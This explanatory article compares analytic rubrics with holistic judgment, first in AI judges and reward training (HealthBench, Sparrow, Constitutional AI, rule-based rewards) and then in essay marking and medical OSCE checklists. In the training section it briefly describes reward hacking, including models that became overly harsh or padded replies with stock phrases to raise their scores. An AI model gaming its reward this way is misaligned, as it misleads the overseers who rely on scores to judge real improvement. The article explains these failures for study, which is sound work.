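# Analytic Rubrics and Holistic Judgment in Overseeing AI Outputs

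## What are analytic and holistic scoring, and how are they used to oversee AI?

Analytic scoring and holistic scoring are two ways of grading work that has no single right answer. In analytic scoring, the grader gives a separate verdict on each of several stated requirements, called criteria, while in holistic scoring the grader gives one verdict on the work as a whole. A criterion for an essay might be "supports its main claim with evidence". Both methods come from education, where examiners use them to mark essays. Developers of artificial intelligence have adopted them because they too must judge the quality of written work, but on a much larger scale. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce more advice, essays and reports than any staff could read.

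Graders often work from a rubric, the full set of criteria for a task together with their weights or score levels. Education researchers tend to reserve the word for tools that describe what poor, middling and good work looks like on each criterion, and they call a plain yes/no list a checklist. AI researchers use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls a rubric "analytic" when it scores separate dimensions of quality and "atomic" when it reduces each criterion to a yes/no question, which makes atomic rubrics the most fine-grained form of analytic scoring.

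The grader may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The grading prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how an AI judge scores analytically. The judge receives one rubric item, some examples with their correct grades, the conversation so far and the response to grade. It returns brief reasoning and a whole-number level, and the process repeats for the next item.

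### Three formats, two of them holistic

The AI literature compares three scoring formats. In additive scoring, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program takes the weighted sum. In whole-rubric scoring, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall number. In rubric-free scoring, the judge sees only the request and the output, and gives an overall number or preference. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried all three, calling them explicit aggregation, implicit aggregation and Direct-Likert.

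The word "holistic" covers both whole-rubric and rubric-free scores. For a whole-rubric score, the judge is given the criteria and decides only how to weigh them, while for a rubric-free score the judge must also supply the criteria, which nobody can inspect. Gunjal and colleagues found that AI judges of every size they tried picked the better of two medical answers more often with the rubric than without it. A result against "holistic scoring" may therefore be due to missing criteria and have no bearing on how to combine them.

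Only additive scoring has an explicit formula. Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Criterion j carries weight w_j, and the verdict c_j is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Then:

score = (w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

When the weights are positive, the division keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a task with seven criteria and a task with twenty share the same scale.

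Suppose a user reports twenty minutes of chest tightness and an aching left arm, and asks what to do. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for naming other warning signs, and 1 each for asking about medication, explaining possible causes and recommending a follow-up appointment. One answer only tells the user to call an ambulance, and earns 5 of 10 points. A more thorough answer names the warning signs, asks about medication, explains the causes and recommends seeing a doctor later in the week, but never mentions an ambulance. It also earns 5 points (2 + 1 + 1 + 1). The formula gives both answers 0.5, though most readers would much prefer the first because it might save the user's life.

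Every verdict in this example is correct, and the criteria are sensible enough. The problem is that adding up the points allows compensation, where a response makes up for a failed criterion by satisfying others. Raising the ambulance criterion to 15 points would change the scores to 0.75 and 0.25, which ranks the answers correctly but still gives the dangerous one a quarter of full marks. A judge giving a whole-rubric score could treat the failed ambulance criterion as decisive and award 1 out of 10, or it could reward the answer's thoroughness. The format doesn't determine which, and a single number doesn't record the reason.

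### HealthBench: a rubric at scale

Some AI outputs need neither analytic nor holistic scoring, because a program can compare a sum with the known answer or run code against tests. Many real requests can't be checked this way. For example, a scientist might attach three papers and ask whether an effect replicates. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-Bench* that requests like this often specify the goal only partly and typically lack a validated reference answer.

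Medical advice has the same character. OpenAI led the development of HealthBench, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that grades medical advice with written criteria. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. The physicians came from 60 countries and had 26 types of medical training, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), a study of AI treatment planning that uses the benchmark. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese medical benchmark, reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

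Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% belonged to a specific conversation, and 30% described content that an answer should avoid. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded each criterion in a separate request. Grading one model on all of HealthBench this way requires at least 48,562 verdicts, compared with 5,000 for holistic scoring.

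HealthBench differs from the simple formula because its criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable behavior. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the program adds up the points a response has earned or lost and divides by the positive points available. A single response can score below zero, but the benchmark clips the final average to between 0 and 1. Penalties can fix the problem in the chest-pain example. A criterion worth −8 for advising the user to wait would lower the thorough answer's score from 0.5 to −0.3 and leave the ambulance answer's at 0.5. But this works only if the rubric's author foresaw that mistake.

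Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" because it sets no minimum coverage. They warn that average scores can reward scattered partial correctness, even in responses that omit key safety checks. Their own metric is stricter, giving no credit until a response meets ten of thirty criteria, but it counts all thirty equally, so a response could earn credit without meeting the most important one. Another weakness of HealthBench is that longer answers have more chances to meet some of the criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later edition, addresses this by adjusting scores for response length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

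### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters or occasions, and validity is how well they track the quality the grader wants to measure. For example, a judge that scored essays by word count would be perfectly reliable but hardly valid.

HealthBench offers a good look at reliability, because several physicians graded the same responses. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts, all on the consensus criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Agreement on the other 77.5% sounds respectable, but some of it is luck. Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out, most commonly with Cohen's kappa:

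kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. By a rough calculation, the physicians' kappa is a little under 0.4.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 82% depends on the particular case, and disagreements are concentrated in borderline responses. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even a written yes/no criterion evidently leaves much to the judgment of the person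 applying it. GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with each other, which is encouraging for AI judges but also means that the human verdicts used to assess them are inconsistent.

Scores on separate criteria may not be independent because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each score. For example, a marker who enjoys an essay's style also thinks better of its evidence. Grading each criterion in a separate request prevents an AI judge from seeing its earlier verdicts, but the judge still reads the whole response each time, so its overall impression can still influence each score.

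Kappa suits yes/no verdicts. For scores on a scale, researchers often prefer a rank correlation, which measures whether two raters put outputs in the same order, whatever numbers they use. Kendall's tau, one common version, goes through pairs of outputs and sets the pairs that both raters order the same way against those they order differently. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, chose tau because AI judges tend to bunch their scores together or shift them relative to human ones. (Comparative judgment goes a step further and asks raters only which of two outputs is better, building a ranking from many such choices.)

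AI judges can agree on how models rank but differ widely on how good the models are. In *K-Bench*, three AI judges scored nine models on scientific requests, where 8 out of 10 meant work that a scientist would accept after minor edits. The judges largely agreed on the ranking, though not on first place. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached 8. Because Brueckner and colleagues had no expert human baseline, the agreement among judges is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

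### From grading outputs to training on the grades

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a judge gives each one a score that serves as the reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score without making the improvement that the score is meant to measure. To detect this, researchers compare the scores of the training judge, which supplies the reward, with those of a reference judge, a separate and usually stronger judge used only to check the result. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's stay flat, the model has probably not improved.

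DeepMind was already using rule-by-rule feedback in 2022 to train its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked human raters about each rule separately. They trained one model to predict violations and others to predict which reply people preferred overall. Sparrow's reward added the two kinds of score together, so it was part analytic and part holistic. Raters agreed more on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule (0.53 on a chance-corrected scale) than on whether it broke one general rule against harm (0.37). However, at least 19 of the 566 dialogues that tested the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered.

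*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's method of replacing human labels for harm with an AI judge and 16 written principles. For each pair of responses, the judge received one randomly chosen principle and picked the response that fit it better. Although the principles resemble a rubric, the judge made an overall choice between two responses rather than scoring each on all 16. The paper also reports an early case of reward hacking, in which models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts.

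In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. Loose instructions had also led some of their human raters to favor replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. So the team broke its policy into yes/no propositions, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or judgmental language. An AI judge estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the reward included a weighted sum of such features, with weights fitted to example rankings. The judge's average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. All of these systems relied on standing lists of rules. In 2025, researchers began to train on rubrics specific to each prompt,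 as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria per prompt.

### Four separate choices

A simple comparison of "analytic" and "holistic" scoring conflates four choices: which criteria to write down, how to judge each one, how to combine the verdicts, and whether anyone optimizes against the result. HealthBench and the three early training systems differ on all four.

| System | Criteria | Verdicts | Combination | Optimization |
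|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 23 general rules | One per rule | Average over rules, plus an overall preference score | Reward for training |
| Constitutional AI | 16 general principles | One choice between two responses, under one principle | A model learns to predict the choices | Reward for training |
| Rule-based rewards | Propositions for each type of request | A probability for each proposition | Weighted sum, plus a helpfulness score | Reward for training |
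| HealthBench | Mostly specific to one conversation | Yes or no for each criterion | Weighted sum with penalties | None in the benchmark itself |

The choices can fail independently. Sparrow's specific rules missed some harms because the criteria did not cover them, so better judging of those rules would not have caught them. HealthBench's physicians reached different verdicts on identical criteria. In the chest-pain example, the criteria and verdicts were both sound, but the method of combining the verdicts let the dangerous answer pass. Optimization adds another problem, because training rewards a model for exploiting any gaps left by the other three choices. A rubric that grades finished answers well may therefore still make a poor reward.

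## Do people mark essays more consistently when they score each criterion separately?

Teachers have long disagreed about how good an essay is. In 1912, Starch and Elliott asked 142 teachers to mark the same two English papers out of 100. The marks ranged from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. In a similar test almost a century later, teachers trained to assess writing gave marks from 50 to 93, according to Jönsson and Balan's *Analytic or Holistic* (2018).

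In experiments where markers have similar training, the total of their separate criterion scores is usually about as consistent as one overall score, while their scores on any single criterion are often less consistent. Scoring each criterion separately does let markers concentrate on one question at a time, and Becker (2011), in *Examining Rubrics Used to Measure Writing Performance in U.S. Intensive English Programs*, counts better reliability among the method's greatest advantages, but the experiments give weaker support for that claim.

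### What the comparisons found

British researchers disagreed on the question in the 1930s and 1940s, as Haswell and Elliot (2019) recount in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*. Around 1934, Hartog and Rhodes had ten teachers mark 75 essays on general impression and another 75 of similar quality criterion by criterion. The analytic marks were more generous and less spread out. A few years later, Cast found that analytic marking separated strong candidates from weak ones best, though general impression did almost as well. In 1949, Wiseman judged general impression the better method, after the county of Devon had spent nine years marking school entrance essays that way.

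The clearest recent evidence for analytic scoring comes from Jönsson and Balan's own experiment. They randomly assigned 24 teachers in Sweden to two ways of grading the same four pupils, who had each written four short texts in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded the texts as they arrived over a semester and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other eleven received all sixteen texts at once and gave only overall grades. Pairs of teachers chose the same overall grade 66% of the time in the first group (Cohen's kappa = .60) and 46% of the time in the second (kappa = .41).

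However, these teachers split the work by assignment, not by criterion, and an "analytic" teacher still gave each text one overall grade. The analytic teachers also saw the pupils' writing several times instead of once, so familiarity may explain part of the gap. With only four pupils to grade, a few borderline cases could shift the figures substantially.

*Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) came closer to a direct test. Ten trained raters at a Turkish university marked 36 essays holistically. Three weeks later they marked the same essays analytically, without being told they had seen them before. The study measured dependability, a form of reliability that also counts differences in raters' strictness as error. Dependability was .43 for one rater's holistic mark and .41 for one rater's analytic mark. When all ten raters'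 marks were averaged, it rose to .88 for holistic marking and .87 for analytic marking.

In a study of 31 teachers in Istanbul, most of them novices and none trained in marking essays, holistic markers agreed with each other more closely than analytic markers did. Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, had two of the teachers mark each of 344 essays. The two marks correlated at .78 when both teachers marked holistically, .68 when both marked analytically, and .60 when they used different methods. The holistic markers had no written rubric. But each condition used different essays, and only 64 essays were marked holistically by both teachers. By a rough calculation, the gap between .78 and .68 could easily be due to chance.

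The largest comparison used the writing of 1,365 German eighth graders. In *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, Schipolowski and Böhme (2016) gave one group of seven raters a five-level overall scale, with sample essays for each level. Another group of seven checked 14 yes/no criteria, such as punctuation, coherence and richness of argument. The typical reliability was .69 for the overall scale and .46 for a single criterion, but the sum of all 14 criteria had a reliability of .73. Raters who marked some of the texts twice also agreed with themselves less often on the criteria than on the overall scale.

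Analytic scoring may improve consistency less for essays than for science answers. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) cites a 1998 comparison by Klein and colleagues that found analytic scores more reliable than holistic ones on school science tasks. Analytic scoring may have helped because science answers contain facts that a marker can check individually. But holistic scoring was faster, and the two sets of scores correlated very highly.

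### Why the results differ

The four main comparisons differ in much more than the scoring method. They also use different reliability statistics, so the figures in the last column of this table are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Training | Did holistic markers have criteria? | Who combined the separate marks? | Reliability, holistic / analytic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jönsson and Balan | None reported | Yes, official grading criteria | The teacher | .41 / .60 |
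| Han and Huang | A short session for each method | Yes | A formula with fixed weights | .43 / .41 |
| Çetin | None | No | A simple sum | .78 / .68 |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | About 80 hours | Yes, with sample essays | A simple sum | .69 / .73 |

Han and Huang suggest that training explains their near tie. This is plausible because training can give holistic markers the shared standard that analytic markers get from a detailed rubric. But training doesn't make up for a vague criterion. After about 80 hours of training, the German raters still disagreed so often about vocabulary that Schipolowski and Böhme dropped that criterion from their later analyses. More detailed wording may help. Han and Huang describe a 2009 study by Knoch in which ten experienced raters marked 100 papers more consistently with detailed descriptions of each level than with sparse ones.

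The length of the scale also matters, because markers give identical scores more often when they have fewer options. If grades one step apart count as agreement, the gap between Jönsson and Balan's groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4 (94% against 90%). The German raters gave identical verdicts 83% of the time on the yes/no criteria and only 57% on the five-level scale. Yet the criteria were less reliable than the scale once Schipolowski and Böhme allowed for chance agreement, so raw agreement can make a checklist look much better than it is.

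Another difference is who turns the separate marks into a total. In both of Jönsson and Balan's groups, the teachers largely agreed on the strengths and weaknesses of each pupil's writing and on who wrote best, but not on the final grade. Jönsson and Balan suspect that teachers weight the same criteria differently. A formula with fixed weights would remove that source of disagreement.

In Han and Huang's data, the share of variation in marks due to differences in raters' general strictness fell from 18% to 10% with analytic scoring. But the share due to disagreements about particular essays, combined with random error, rose from 40% to 50%, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

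### The statistical case for splitting

There is a good mathematical reason to expect many small judgments to beat one large one. If one score has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the total of k such scores:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, each with a reliability of .4, meaning that 40% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays and 60% is marking error. The total score then has a reliability of (5 × .4) / (1 + 4 × .4) = 2 / 2.6, or about .77.

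The gain arises because errors partly cancel while real differences add up. When a marker adds five scores, the variance due to real differences grows 25-fold, from .4 to 10, but the variance due to error grows only fivefold, from .6 to 3. Real differences make up 10/13 of the total variance, which is again .77.

The formula assumes that all five criteria reflect the same underlying quality and that errors on different criteria are uncorrelated. The halo effect violates the second assumption. A marker who likes an essay's opening may be too generous on all five criteria, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the errors on any two criteria correlate at .5, the error variance in the total rises from 3 to 9, and reliability falls to 10/19, or .53. If the errors correlate perfectly, reliability falls back to .4, so the four extra scores don't improve it.

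The halo effect can also make unreliable marks look reliable. In the example with errors correlated at .5, one marker's scores on different criteria would correlate at .7, because they share both the essay's real quality and the marker's errors. A researcher who put .7 into the formula would report a reliability of .92, when it is actually .53. Comparing the marker's total with a second marker's total avoids this error.

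The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, describing raters "suffusing ratings of special features with a halo". Lai and colleagues measured it in essay marking by varying how many criteria each person scored. Their raters, in groups of about 40, marked 2,000 seventh-grade essays for development, organization, voice and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation). Four groups scored one criterion each, and another group scored all four.

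Scores on the four criteria correlated at between .42 and .63 when different people scored them, and at between .55 and .75 when one person scored them all. Raters who scored all four criteria also agreed less with one another on each one. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, but the groups had similar training and qualifying results, so the halo effect is the most likely explanation.

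Giving each criterion to a different person did not make the scores fully independent. The best-fitting statistical model still included a common influence on all the single-criterion scores, which Lai and colleagues found puzzling. Perhaps people who score only organization have still read the whole essay and formed a view of it, or perhaps good writers tend to be good at everything. Even with separate raters, Lai and colleagues could distinguish at most two qualities, conventions and everything else.

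The German results fell well short of the formula's prediction. Fourteen criteria with a reliability of .46 should produce a total with a reliability of about .92, but the actual figure was .73, about what the formula predicts for three independent criteria. Some of the shortfall is not a scoring problem, since spelling and argument are partly different skills. But each rater scored all 14 criteria for an essay before moving to the next essay, which can cause a halo effect. The scoring rules also spread some errors across criteria. If a rater wrongly decided that a pupil had misunderstood the task, the pupil automatically failed the other four content criteria too.

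The formula also applies to adding markers, where its assumption of independent errors is safer because each marker forms a separate impression. In Han and Huang's data, averaging two raters' holistic marks raises dependability from .43 to .60, and averaging four raises it to .75. Examiners in Devon had used this approach since 1940, averaging the marks of four teachers who each read the essay quickly. Two of the German holistic raters together would reach about .82, compared with .73 for one analytic rater's total. If two quick readings take no more time than one detailed reading, they are the better choice for an examiner who needs only a final mark.

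### Consistent marks can still be wrong

Adding markers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. For *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two answers to an exam question about economic globalization. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered it fully and used sources, but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 students, many of them new teachers, each marked one of the answers out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 points for mechanics.

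The rubric made the marks less consistent. Marks for the same essay spread more widely, with the standard deviation rising from between 10 and 13 points to between 14 and 15. The rubric also did not focus students on content. In both groups, it shifted the marks in favor of the polished non-answer relative to the correct answer. Education students who used the rubric gave the non-answer an average of 68 and the correct answer 58.5, a gap of 9.5 points, compared with 7 points without the rubric. Business students who used it gave the non-answer about 58 and the correct answer about 59, favoring the correct answer by about 1 point, compared with 5 points without the rubric.

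The separate scores suggest a halo effect. In the combined results, the non-answer scored about 9.4 points higher than the correct answer, but only 2.5 of those points came from the mechanics criterion. On the criterion for answering the question, the non-answer scored 18.2 out of 25 and the correct answer 16.1. The non-answer also received 8.7 out of 15 for citations, although it had none.

This was a severe test, because almost none of the students had any training with the rubric and they always used it second. Rezaei and Lovorn also point out that their essays set polish against content, whereas good writers usually know their subject too. So the experiment shows that a rubric alone doesn't prevent style from swaying markers, but not how often this distorts real marks.

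Royce Sadler, a specialist in university assessment, argues that a deeper problem would remain even if markers made no mistakes. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) observes that published rubrics for essays commonly list 6 to 12 criteria. An earlier search of such lists had found more than 50 criteria and was still incomplete. Any practical rubric therefore includes only some of the possible criteria, and some essays will have important merits or faults that it leaves out.

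Sadler proposes that a set of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find or write an outstanding essay that fails to excel on some of them, or a mediocre essay that is strong on all of them. Sadler reports that experienced markers come across both kinds. They may call an essay brilliant although its criterion scores don't add up to a top grade, or ordinary although it does well on every criterion.

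Markers face a dilemma when an essay's decisive quality isn't on the list of criteria that students received. If they count it, they break the promise that only the listed criteria matter, but if they ignore it, they give a grade they believe is wrong. Many markers quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they had in mind, so the separate scores reflect a holistic judgment.

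Sadler's evidence for these habits comes mainly from conversations with academics, so it doesn't establish how common they are. Sadler also exempts tasks whose criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical design that needs only to be effective, efficient and robust. Schipolowski and Böhme concluded that their two methods measured the same writing ability, but their pupils wrote only 76 to 100 words per task on average, which leaves little room for the kind of brilliance Sadler has in mind, which the criteria don't list.

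The crux is which judgment to trust when the total and the overall impression disagree. Sadler is inclined to trust the impression, as was Wiseman, who often found that the obviously best essay did not come top under analytic marking. But Rezaei and Lovorn's markers also had strong impressions, and theirs rewarded good grammar over a correct answer. Comparing one method with the other can't settle this, because neither is an independent measure of quality. Wiseman's own suggestion was to follow the pupils into grammar school and see how they did there. (Later researchers have also asked markers to choose between pairs of essays, which avoids scores altogether.)

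Defenders of rubrics argue that even if separate scores don't make marking more accurate, they show students why they received a mark and give them something specific to dispute. Sadler accepts that this openness is a large part of the method's appeal, but objects that the explanation is misleading if the marker chose the grade first and filled in the scores afterward. Markers may also agree on a grade but give conflicting accounts of the essay's strengths, which makes their feedback hard to use.

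Still, a dubious explanation of a mark is easier to challenge than no explanation. Anyone can see that an essay without sources shouldn't receive 8.7 out of 15 for citations. If the same markers had given only an overall mark of 68, nobody could have seen that mistake. Making such mistakes visible can justify a rubric even where analytic scoring doesn't make marks more consistent.

### Writing to the rubric

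Once pupils know the criteria, they may write to satisfy them at the expense of everything else. Mabry called this "writing to the rubric" in the title of a 1999 article. Such pupils would be expected to produce essays like Sadler's, which does well on every criterion but is mediocre. Rezaei and Lovorn place Mabry among the critics who think rubrics reduce writing to isolated features. They also cite Wilson's 2007 argument that rubrics narrow teachers' own idea of good writing too early.

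The evidence that this happens is much weaker than the evidence on marking. Mabry's and Wilson's case is largely an argument about teaching, and the experiments above can't test it because they varied how people marked, not what pupils knew when they wrote. Sadler shows that there can be a gap between the criteria and overall quality, but not that pupils learn to exploit it.

A good test would be to show the criteria to some pupils and not to others, then have readers who had never seen the rubric judge both sets of essays. If the first group scored higher on the rubric but no better with those readers, the pupils would have learned to satisfy the rubric without learning to write better. Rising rubric scores alone aren't enough to tell this from real improvement, since pupils who learn to support their claims with evidence will also score higher on a criterion for evidence.

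## What have checklists in medicine shown about reliability and box-ticking?

In an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues, which Mahmoud (2023) recounts in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, medical students treated patients differently depending on how they expected to be scored. Some expected examiners to use a checklist and others expected broader ratings, and each group did better on the kind of scoring it expected. Students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information, while the others asked more open questions and put more effort into building a relationship with the patient.

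Medicine uses checklists for two different purposes. Examiners use them to score a clinician's performance, and clinicians use them to guide their own work, as a surgical team does when it runs through a list before the first incision. Evidence that checklists work for one purpose doesn't show that they work for the other. For example, a list that reminds a surgeon to give antibiotics can save lives without measuring the surgeon's skill.

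### Scoring clinicians at timed stations

Most of the evidence on scoring comes from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which candidates move through a series of timed stations. At each station, an examiner scores them on a task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. Examiners traditionally use a checklist of steps, marking each one done or not done. The usual alternative is a global rating of how well the candidate performed.

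Global ratings are often not fully holistic, because many add up scores on a few broad criteria. In Mahmoud's own study of 71 students in Riyadh, examiners rated four broad areas, including empathy and communication, and the total was the student's score. In other examinations, examiners give a single overall grade. Studies comparing checklists with global ratings therefore mix the question of whether criteria should be narrow or broad with the question of whether to use separate criteria at all.

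### Which scores are more consistent?

The broadest comparison, a 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues, covered 45 studies of simulated tasks such as surgery and resuscitation. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites it as evidence that checklists are better than their critics had thought.

Two smaller studies help explain the pooled results. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) asked 12 raters to score videos of 12 students at four stations, with tasks such as stitching skin and putting a halter on a cow. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 45 doctors make ultrasound scans of the same healthy man's heart, and two experts independently rated ten of the scans.

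| Comparison | What the figure measures | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilgen and colleagues | Agreement between raters | .81 | .78 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Consistency between stations | .69 | .80 |
| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Consistency across raters and stations | .76 | .86 |
| Read and colleagues, novice raters | Consistency across raters and stations | .42 | .70 |
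| Nielsen and colleagues | Agreement between raters | .95 | .61 |
| Mahmoud, three groups of students | Consistency between stations | .80, .43, .76 | .77, .46, .73 |

In the pooled data, raters who watch the same performance agree with each other about equally well whether they use checklists or global ratings. Scores from global ratings are more consistent between stations, meaning a candidate who scores well at one station is more likely to score well at the others.

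The veterinary study shows where such a difference can come from. Its raters used a yes/no checklist of 8 to 40 items and then a "global" scale that was really a sum of 6 to 8 ratings from 1 to 5. Read and colleagues analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. With six raters in each group and four stations, the formula is:

reliability = S / (S + SR/6 + ST/4 + E/24)

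S is the variance due to consistent differences between students. SR comes from raters disagreeing about particular students, ST comes from students doing better at some stations than at others, and E is the remaining variance. For the experienced raters' checklist scores, this gives 47.2 / (47.2 + 1.8 + 9.2 + 4.1), or .76.

The noise, which is everything in the denominator except S, was about 15 for the checklist and 14 for the global scale, but S was 47 for the checklist and 88 for the global scale. The novices' figures were similar, with noise of 25 for the checklist and 23 for the global scale, and S of 18 and 54. The checklist added little more noise than the global scale, but it gave students scores that were too similar to rank them well. At one station, the experienced raters' checklist scores averaged 91%, which left little room for the best students to stand out, while their global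 scores averaged 69%.

The raters always filled in the checklist first, which may have sharpened their global ratings. Regehr and colleagues examined this in a 1998 surgical study, cited by Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015) in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*. Consistency between stations was .79 for checklists, .85 for global ratings alone, and .89 for global ratings by examiners who also completed a checklist, so most of the advantage of global ratings remained without the checklist. A harder objection to answer is that a confident manner that impresses every rater also raises S, whether or not confident students are more skilled.

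Much of the checklist's apparent advantage in the ultrasound study seems to come from its longer scale. The checklist ran to 440 points and the global scale had five levels, so a one-point disagreement mattered far more on the global scale. When Nielsen and colleagues collapsed the checklist to five levels, agreement fell from .95 to .66, close to the global figure of .61. The finer scale is still a practical benefit of adding up many items, since no examiner could use hundreds of levels in one overall grade. However, the experts graded each aspect of each image from 0 to 5, whereas checklist items are usually marked done or not done.

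Specific items do not guarantee agreement either. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters rescored videos of 22 trainee doctors, and their agreement was only .30 on whether steps were correct and .39 on whether they were timely. By contrast, *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports agreement of .99 on a 22-item list for washing and putting on a gown and gloves. Chumley (2008) gives a likely reason in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*: checklists are ideal for procedures with one best sequence, such as starting an intravenous line, but no two students will investigate an undiagnosed patient in the same way.

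### Similar rankings, different verdicts

Checklists and global ratings usually rank candidates similarly. The correlation between the two was .86 in Mahmoud's study. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, reports a correlation of .92 in a final examination of 36 students in Rwanda. In both studies the same examiner gave both scores, so a halo effect may account for some of the agreement.

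Checklist scores and overall grades match much less closely at single stations. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, followed 93 Saudi students through two examinations of ten stations each. Scores were consistent across each examination as a whole (.85 and .81), but the checklist and the single overall grade shared between 35% and 87% of their variation, depending on the station. The lowest figure came from a station where students averaged 98%, so there was little variation to share. Two history-taking stations also had low figures, of 40% and 45%, which a lack of variation doesn't explain.

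Such gaps matter most near the pass mark. At one station in a British medical school, Pell and colleagues found that 26 of 230 students passed on the checklist although the examiner had graded them only borderline overall, and nine failed although the examiner had given them a clear pass. Pell and colleagues say these mismatches often arise when the examiner notices something the checklist leaves out, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behavior.

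In Rwanda, no student failed any station on the checklist, while examiners' global ratings produced six failures in 540 encounters. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that global ratings discriminate better. That may be right, but six failures are few, and no independent evidence confirms that those students deserved to fail. The global ratings were also more generous on average, and every student passed on them at two stations.

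The few independent measures available give mixed results. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, trainees' marks on a knowledge test correlated weakly with their global ratings (.27) and did not correlate significantly with their checklist scores (.14). Other comparisons have found no such difference between global ratings and checklists.

### Experts who score lower than students

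The best-known evidence against checklists comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which tested 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 doctors training in family medicine and 14 qualified family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing patients, for 15 minutes each, and an examiner completed both a yes/no checklist and a global rating. The qualified physicians scored significantly higher than the other groups on the global ratings but significantly lower on the checklists.

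According to Chumley, experts leave boxes empty because they need fewer steps to reach a decision. Checklists also give credit for a question regardless of why the candidate asked it. Chumley imagines two students who both ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggests migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions. An observing physician could tell the students apart, but the checklist gives them the same points.

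The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis, so the evidence that the physicians interviewed better comes from the examiners' impressions. This weakens the finding, because examiners may simply prefer an older, more assured interviewer. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) accepted that better scoring would require knowing how experts' interviews objectively differ from novices', and went back to videotapes to find out.

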